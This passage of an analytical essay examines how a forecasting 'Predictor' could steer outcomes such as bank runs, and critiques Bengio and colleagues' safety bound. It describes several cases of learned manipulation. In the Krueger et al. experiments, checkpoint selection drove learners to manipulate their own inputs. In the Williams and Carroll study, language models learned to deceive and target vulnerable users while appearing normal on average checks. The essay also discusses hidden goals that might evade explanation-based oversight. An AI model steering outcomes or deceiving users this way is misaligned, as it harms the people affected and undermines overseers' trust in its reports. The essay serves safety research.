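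The draw has to be random. If the operators withheld forecasts only for banks they privately considered sound, 6 failures out of 20 would be unsurprising even if forecasts had no effect. The guardrail also withholds forecasts, but it selects cases by their predicted harm, so the banks whose forecasts it withholds may differ from the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasure design also uses a random draw, but to decide when their Oracle gets a reward. Here the draw only provides evidence for a later dataset, and nobody rewards the Predictor for the results.

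The Predictor wouldn't choose to run such an experiment, because it has no drive to settle open questions. Fornasiere and colleagues want to avoid that drive. People would have to write the random draw into the scaffold and decide when withholding a forecast is acceptable. Withholding a forecast that causes runs does little harm, but withholding a correct warning about a Covid wave could lead to deaths.

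Withholding forecasts also shows only what happens when the system publishes nothing, while the scaffold needs an estimate of what happens when the system publishes a forecast of 30 percent. The outcomes can differ, especially if depositors take silence as bad news.

Panic can also spread between banks. Suppose the system withholds its forecast for one bank while publishing 95 percent for all its neighbours. Depositors may run on that bank too, and its failure will look like evidence that forecasts don't matter, even though withholding all the forecasts would have saved every bank. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such spillovers, because it assumes that a forecast affects only the person it is about. Withholding forecasts for whole regions at a time might work better for bank runs, but it would provide far fewer independent tests.

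### Learning from variation that already exists

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which developers can learn the effect of forecasts without withholding any, provided someone recorded the forecasts when the system made them.

In one case, the forecasts already contain random noise, perhaps because the developers added it to protect people's privacy. Similar people then receive different forecasts, and the second model can compare their outcomes. A small amount of noise was enough in the simulations, but limited noise reveals only the effects of nearby forecasts. If the system publishes forecasts between 90 and 100 percent for the struggling banks, every forecast in that range causes runs, and 95 percent of the banks fail whichever one it publishes. A straight line through these results would imply that a 30 percent forecast wouldn't save any banks either. Mendler-Dünner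 and colleagues warn against extrapolating that far and recommend changing forecasts gradually.

Rounding can also help show whether a published forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the scaffold publishes only multiples of 5 percent. A bank with a raw estimate of 47.4 percent gets a published forecast of 45 percent, and a nearly identical bank at 47.6 percent gets 50 percent. If 30 percent of the banks just below the cutoff fail and 95 percent of those just above it do, the published forecast almost certainly caused the difference. This comparison measures the effect only near the cutoff. To extend it to other banks, developers have to assume the forecast adds the same amount to every bank's risk.

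The third situation arises when the forecasting formula is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose a bank's risk depends on its debt $x$ in a straight line, plus an effect $\beta$ of the forecast $\hat{y}$, and the forecast contains a squared term:

$$y = \alpha x + \beta\hat{y}, \qquad \hat{y} = \gamma x^2 + \xi x$$

Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the forecast. The curve's size is $\beta\gamma$, and the developers know $\gamma$, so they can work out $\beta$. This method can fail for banks because debt itself may have a curved effect on risk. The developers would then wrongly attribute that curve to the forecast, and they couldn't detect the mistake from the records alone.

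Comparing successive years is even less reliable. Hardt's calculation from two rounds of retraining recovers the strength of the feedback, 0.4 for the shops, only if nothing else changes. Suppose a weak economy adds 5 points to the closure rate in the second year. The forecasts then go from 80 to 52 to 45.8 percent, and the same calculation gives 0.22. Hardt notes that the method needs further assumptions when conditions drift. Gao and colleagues instead estimate the effect by deliberately perturbing the deployed policy, which again requires an experiment.

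A Bayesian Predictor could combine all of these sources and weigh each by how plausible its assumptions are, which is an advantage over relying on one method. But it can't extract a distinction that none of the records contain, so what the developers choose to collect still matters.

### Small tests with invented stakes

Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy opportunities for performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset, to isolate the effect of a published forecast. They don't describe a particular test. One possibility is a game in which volunteers play depositors with a few dollars each and read a forecast before deciding whether to withdraw. If the experimenters draw the forecast at random for each group, they can measure how people respond to every value from 0 to 100 percent, including forecasts that nobody would risk publishing about a real bank.

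A run's own forecasts must not influence the records it trains on, so the forecasts in these games would have to come from a random number generator, a person or an earlier version of the system. The ban on rewarding the Predictor for outcomes would also apply to the games.

The main uncertainty is whether volunteers behave like real depositors. If people with their savings at stake panic at lower forecasts than volunteers do, a Predictor that relied on the games would be wrong about which forecasts are safe. The exact posterior should still spread probability over a range of thresholds, because other causal models would allow the two groups to differ.

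The games could still provide evidence that forecasts can cause runs, which would make a few real observations more informative. If the games reduced the probability that forecasts have no effect from 89 to 50 percent, seeing one bank survive after the system randomly withheld its forecast would reduce that probability to 7 percent. Without the games, the same observation would reduce it only to 36 percent, which is still too high for a low forecast to pass the scaffold's test.

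## How selection and imperfect training could bring steering back

A later Predictor trained on records of past forecasts and their results can learn how depositors react to forecasts. But if developers use the same records to decide which version of the Predictor to keep, they can reward steering even though training did not.

### Results as data and results as selection

Suppose developers test two saved versions of the Predictor in two regions with struggling banks like those in the earlier examples, where depositors run if the forecast reaches 50 percent. The versions' estimates differ slightly, so the system publishes 30 percent in the first region and 95 percent in the second. Both forecasts are correct once published.

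If the developers add the results to the next dataset, the next Predictor can learn that a 95 percent forecast causes banks to fail that would have survived after a 30 percent forecast. If they instead score the two versions and keep the better one, they will probably keep the version that forecasts 95 percent and causes more failures, because its expected Brier loss is 0.0475, compared with 0.21 for the version that forecasts 30 percent. With only ten banks in each region, the 95 percent version would score better about 95 percent of the time.

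Bengio and colleagues allow the first use and forbid the second. This kind of selection can favour steering even if both versions were trained flawlessly, as long as they differ in a way that affects the score.

### Where selection can enter

A company could easily break this rule by accident. Customers pay for accuracy on live events, so that accuracy is a natural test for a new checkpoint.

Developers also choose settings for retraining, such as how many years of records to use. In the earlier example of a one-year recession, developers who used only the latest year ended up publishing forecasts of 95 percent for the struggling banks, while those who averaged over eleven years returned to about 30 percent. A team that tries both settings and compares their accuracy over the following years will prefer to use only the latest year. Each training run still uses a fixed dataset, and the team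 can choose the setting without looking at any individual bank's forecast.

Even a test on old records can favour steering if each setting has its own region. Earlier forecasts will have made one region's banks easier to predict, which improves the Brier score on that region's records. The loss that Bengio and colleagues specify would avoid this problem because it has no term for how unpredictable the outcomes are.

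Customers' choices can also select for steering. If several companies sell forecasts and regulators subscribe to the one with the best record, the versions that make events predictable will spread. This can happen without any developer breaking the ban on outcome-dependent signals, because the ban applies to the training process. Some companies may also want the influence for its own sake. Fybish and Susnjak note that firms whose predictions strongly affect people can steer them towards more profitable outcomes.

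A checkpoint with a good live record can also be inaccurate elsewhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well a model's performance carries over to new people when its predictions change behaviour. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A checkpoint could therefore look accurate on an app's existing users because they acted on its forecasts, and then predict poorly for new users.

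### The hidden-incentives experiment

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a selection step can produce steering in learners that otherwise don't steer. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news site's algorithm can raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

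Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. By these definitions, a forecaster judged on live accuracy has an incentive to steer, and training it only on old records hides that incentive. They describe this use of old records as common but potentially brittle, because a small change to the training procedure can reveal the incentive.

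The change they tested was *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The learners' own training is the inner loop, and this selection is the outer loop.

Their first test asks a learner to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the learner's prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying on the next step. With a variance of $\sigma^2$ for that other number and 1 for the first, the long-run squared error per step is

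$$\sigma^2 + 1 \ \text{ for honest predictions} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + 0.25 \ \text{ for a prediction just above } 0.5$$

Manipulation is therefore advantageous whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. Ordinary training lowers only the current step's error, and learners trained this way did not learn to manipulate. When Krueger and colleagues added the outer loop with a large population, learners often moved above 0.5.

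The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next move. The designers want a learner that considers only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating is a failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve its own future conditions. Learners almost never settled on cooperation without the outer loop, but they often did with it, especially in large populations and when selection was frequent.

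Selection still had this effect when it took place after every step, too soon for any later benefit to count. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it already benefits from better conditions. The outer loop then favours its current behaviour, although its earlier behaviour produced those conditions. Even without an outer loop, the same correlation distorted Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience. Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from starting conditions the researchers had chosen to make this possible.

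The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of reader increased that type's interest in the topic, and types that liked what they saw visited more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks and were selected for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. The readership typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

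Some of this shift would happen with any recommender, because the researchers built it into the simulation, so they compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below 60 percent, and more when it was above. This suggests that only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive, which would be worrying for stronger systems. But the result comes from one toy simulation, and the pattern held only if the readership started out fairly even and changed faster than readers' interests did.

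### Rotating the learners and scoring unread forecasts

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its conditions, a competitor then gets the benefit. In the first two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping also fixed all the Q-learning runs.

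For the news site, swapping had no noticeable effect on the shift that selection caused. The copies drifted apart, so a recommender suited to one readership might be wrong for the next.

Self-fulfilling forecasts pose a different problem for context swapping. Swapping removes benefits that arrive later, but a self-fulfilling forecast of a bank run improves the score on the event it predicts. The version that publishes 95 percent would have an expected loss of 0.0475 in every region it visited.

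Developers could instead compare versions only on forecasts that nobody has read. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) supports this by analyzing question-answering systems rewarded for correct answers. If the operators randomly choose whether to read or reward each answer, the system can't influence the world in the cases where it would gain from doing so. The counterfactual Oracle relies on the same principle.

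Suppose developers pick some struggling banks at random, withhold the forecasts for them, and find that 30 percent fail. A version that would have published 30 percent has a loss of 0.21, while one that would have published 95 percent has a loss of 0.63, so the test no longer favours the forecast that would cause a bank run. However, the test can't show which version best predicts what happens after people read a forecast, and the scaffold depends on those predictions.

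Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 experiment with language models. The closest test is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which used reinforcement learning to reward language models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which a check of average behaviour could easily miss. Because the reward was part of training, the study demonstrates what the Scientist AI's ban is meant to prevent, but it doesn't measure how strongly a later selection step would act on a Predictor trained without such rewards.

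### Questions that training leaves open

Selection can most affect the Predictor's answers where training doesn't determine them. The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI warned about questions that condition on something with zero probability, because any answer to them satisfies the training objective. This gives the Predictor no reason to steer, but if selection on live results introduced a preference into those answers, further training wouldn't remove it.

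Another reason to treat forecasts as interventions is that some of the scaffold's own questions could otherwise have conditions with zero probability. Suppose the scaffold's rule always selects 30 percent for struggling banks, and the Predictor can work this out from the code. The statement "the system published 95 percent" then has zero probability, so a question conditioned on it has no definite answer. The question does have one if it uses do(95 percent) instead, because the causal models describe how depositors would react to that forecast even if the code would never release it.

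Interventions don't help with the other conditions in a question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains why very unlikely conditions are dangerous even when the posterior is well defined. Developers can condition a model on an observation, but they can't condition it on the observation being genuine. If the observation is less probable than the existence of a hostile superintelligent AI that could fake it, the model should predict that AI's output.

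Suppose a question assumes that a bank's depositors all stayed calm after a 95 percent forecast, and the chance of that really happening is one in a million. If the Predictor assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to somebody having faked such a record, fakery is 10 times as likely as real calm, so its answer will mostly reflect what a forger would do. More training can't correct this because the exact posterior gives the same answer. The 2025 remedy of rejecting extremely improbable questions still applies, but the cut-off has to be well above the probability of fakery.

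### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Most questions have a definite answer, and an imperfectly trained Predictor will get some of them wrong. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that its errors are unlikely to combine into a harmful plan. They call a Predictor *dangerous* for a harm $H$ if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with publishing nothing. They calculate these log-odds from the exact posterior.

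They then sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, groups with about the same training loss. Their Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks have random weights. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

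Suppose Predictors fall into three bands, in which 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in a million are dangerous before training, and training multiplies each share by at most 5. After training, at most 5 in 10,000 are dangerous in the worst band. The overall share is a weighted average of the shares in the three bands, so it can't exceed the largest of them and is also at most 5 in 10,000.

This calculation doesn't use honesty or Bayes' rule, so it would work for any training method. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 10,000, the theorem would still be true, but it would show only that the probability is at most 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra given the limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$. The safety argument therefore depends on their reasons for thinking that both factors are small.

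They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together, and most ways of being wrong don't produce such a pattern. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if danger happened to correlate with a feature of the network that affects how fast it learns. Consequence invariance supports only the second expectation.

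Selecting among versions of a model by their live results would supply the missing signal that favors steering. Picking the best of 20 versions can make a property at most 20 times as likely in the selected version. If one version in a trillion is dangerous, the risk remains tiny. If one in 100 is, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of the 20 is dangerous, and it may well get the best live results. Repeatedly copying and varying the winners, as in population-based training, can multiply the effect.

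Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could train many networks and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so ordinary sampling would find few in the low-loss bands, which matter most. The paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics to address this. It also proposes checking whether information available to the training process, such as gradients, can predict which Predictors with the same loss are dangerous.

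### Where the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ comes from

To illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine one that serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If 1 percent of Predictors in a loss band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

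$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper says that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the result of the example is so small because it treats errors as independent. Suppose instead that one Predictor in 100 can't detect gradual emotional harm and misjudges every turn that involves it. The error rate on each turn is still 1 percent, but the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is now also 1 percent. A neural network uses the same weights to answer many questions, so related errors tend to occur together. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the argument for rarity can fail if the harmful errors are a kind shared by many networks with the same loss.

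The appendix also gives a geometric version of the argument, in which a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question. It includes a formula for an upper limit on the chance that a few dangerous questions account for a large part of the total squared error. The formula appears to be wrong, because it takes the relative entropy of two fractions in the wrong order. With 2 dangerous questions out of 100, the exact chance that they account for at least half of the squared error is $0.5^{49}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. The formula gives an upper limit of about $2 \times 10^{-28}$, far below the exact value. Reversing the order gives a valid limit of about $10^{-13}$. Theorem 5.26 doesn't use this formula, and the chance is still tiny, but the mistake makes dangerous Predictors look much rarer than they are in this model.

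### A bank run needs only one wrong answer

A bank run doesn't require a long series of misjudgments. Suppose depositors at a struggling bank will withdraw their money if the forecast chance of failure reaches 29 percent, and the posterior reflects this. The bank has a 30 percent chance of failing if the system stays silent and a 95 percent chance if the depositors run. With the exact posterior, 95 percent is the only forecast that would still be accurate once published. The guardrail blocks that forecast, so the depositors stay.

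Now suppose the trained Predictor wrongly puts the depositors' limit at 31 percent. It then estimates a 30 percent chance of failure if the system publishes 30 percent, when the posterior probability is 95 percent. The 30 percent forecast therefore passes the scaffold's consistency check. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system publishes 30 percent. Since the harm is the bank's failure, this is the same query and returns the same wrong estimate. The guardrail detects no added risk, so the system publishes the forecast and the run begins.

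This Predictor meets the definition of dangerous for any limit below 3.8 in log-odds. The theorem therefore covers it formally, but gives little reassurance. If one Predictor in 100 in some band makes this error, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least 1 percent. The chatbot example becomes less likely with every additional error it needs, whereas a bank run becomes more likely with every additional bank. With 100 such banks and independent errors, the share of Predictors that start at least one run is

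$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The error would barely change the training loss. Suppose the loss is the average squared distance from the posterior, and the question about this bank makes up one in 100,000 training questions. An error of 65 points on it adds about 0.000004 to the loss. Ordinary errors of 3 points on every question add 0.0009, more than 200 times as much. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum total weight. This helps, but that weight would have to be divided among a great many questions.

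Untrained networks create another difficulty, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ counts the worst band at the start of training. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting networks with estimates near 50 percent, arguing that a guardrail failure requires a low estimate of harm. But their guardrail compares the estimated harm with and without publication. If both estimates are near 50 percent, the difference is almost zero, and the guardrail releases a forecast near 50 percent. If a bank's depositors run when the forecast reaches 50 percent, roughly half of these untrained networks would publish a forecast high enough to start a run.

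$R_{\text{shell}}$ is then about one half. Since $C_{\text{bad}}$ can't be less than 1, the bound stays at about one half or higher no matter how good training is. The appendix gives a sharper version of the theorem that avoids this by counting only the bands that training reaches. That version still requires dangerous Predictors to be rare in those bands, which is doubtful for harms that a single answer can cause.

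### How Bengio and colleagues limit the claim

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to prevent such accidents. Their argument covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computing. This limit is reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals, since a wrong estimate of when depositors will panic is no evidence that the Predictor has a hidden goal of making a bank fail.

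They also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded forecasts become safe if the posterior's are. But for a bank run, the Predictor has to be close to the posterior on the particular question that matters, and their accuracy assumption doesn't guarantee this for rare questions.

The exclusion also leaves out an important intermediate case, in which errors all push in the same direction although no plan connects them. If the Predictor puts the depositors' limit two points too high at every bank, that one mistaken belief could start runs across a whole country. The appendix measures a harm's difficulty by the number of independent errors that must occur together, and here that number is one. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case, a systematic misunderstanding of language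 that happens to favour some harm. They reply that such Predictors would count as dangerous, and so must be rare and must not become more common through training. But the argument needs to establish both claims, and a simple shared mistake may not be rare.

They also respond to the worry that a network could develop an inner process that pursues a goal nobody rewarded. They argue that such a process couldn't cause serious harm without either showing up in the explanations the system generates or producing a consistent pattern of false answers, which would raise the loss and be rare. They concede that beliefs the network can't express in words might not appear in the explanations.

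This reply is fairly convincing for a goal such as escaping human control, which would probably require the guardrail to misjudge many different actions. It is weaker for a goal that a few well-placed forecasts could achieve, because the process could pursue that goal and still answer honestly almost all the time. The models that Williams and Carroll trained behaved roughly this way, but training had rewarded them for it. Without such a reward, or selection that acts like one, there is no known reason for training to favour a process that steers towards bank failures over one that steers towards banks surviving.
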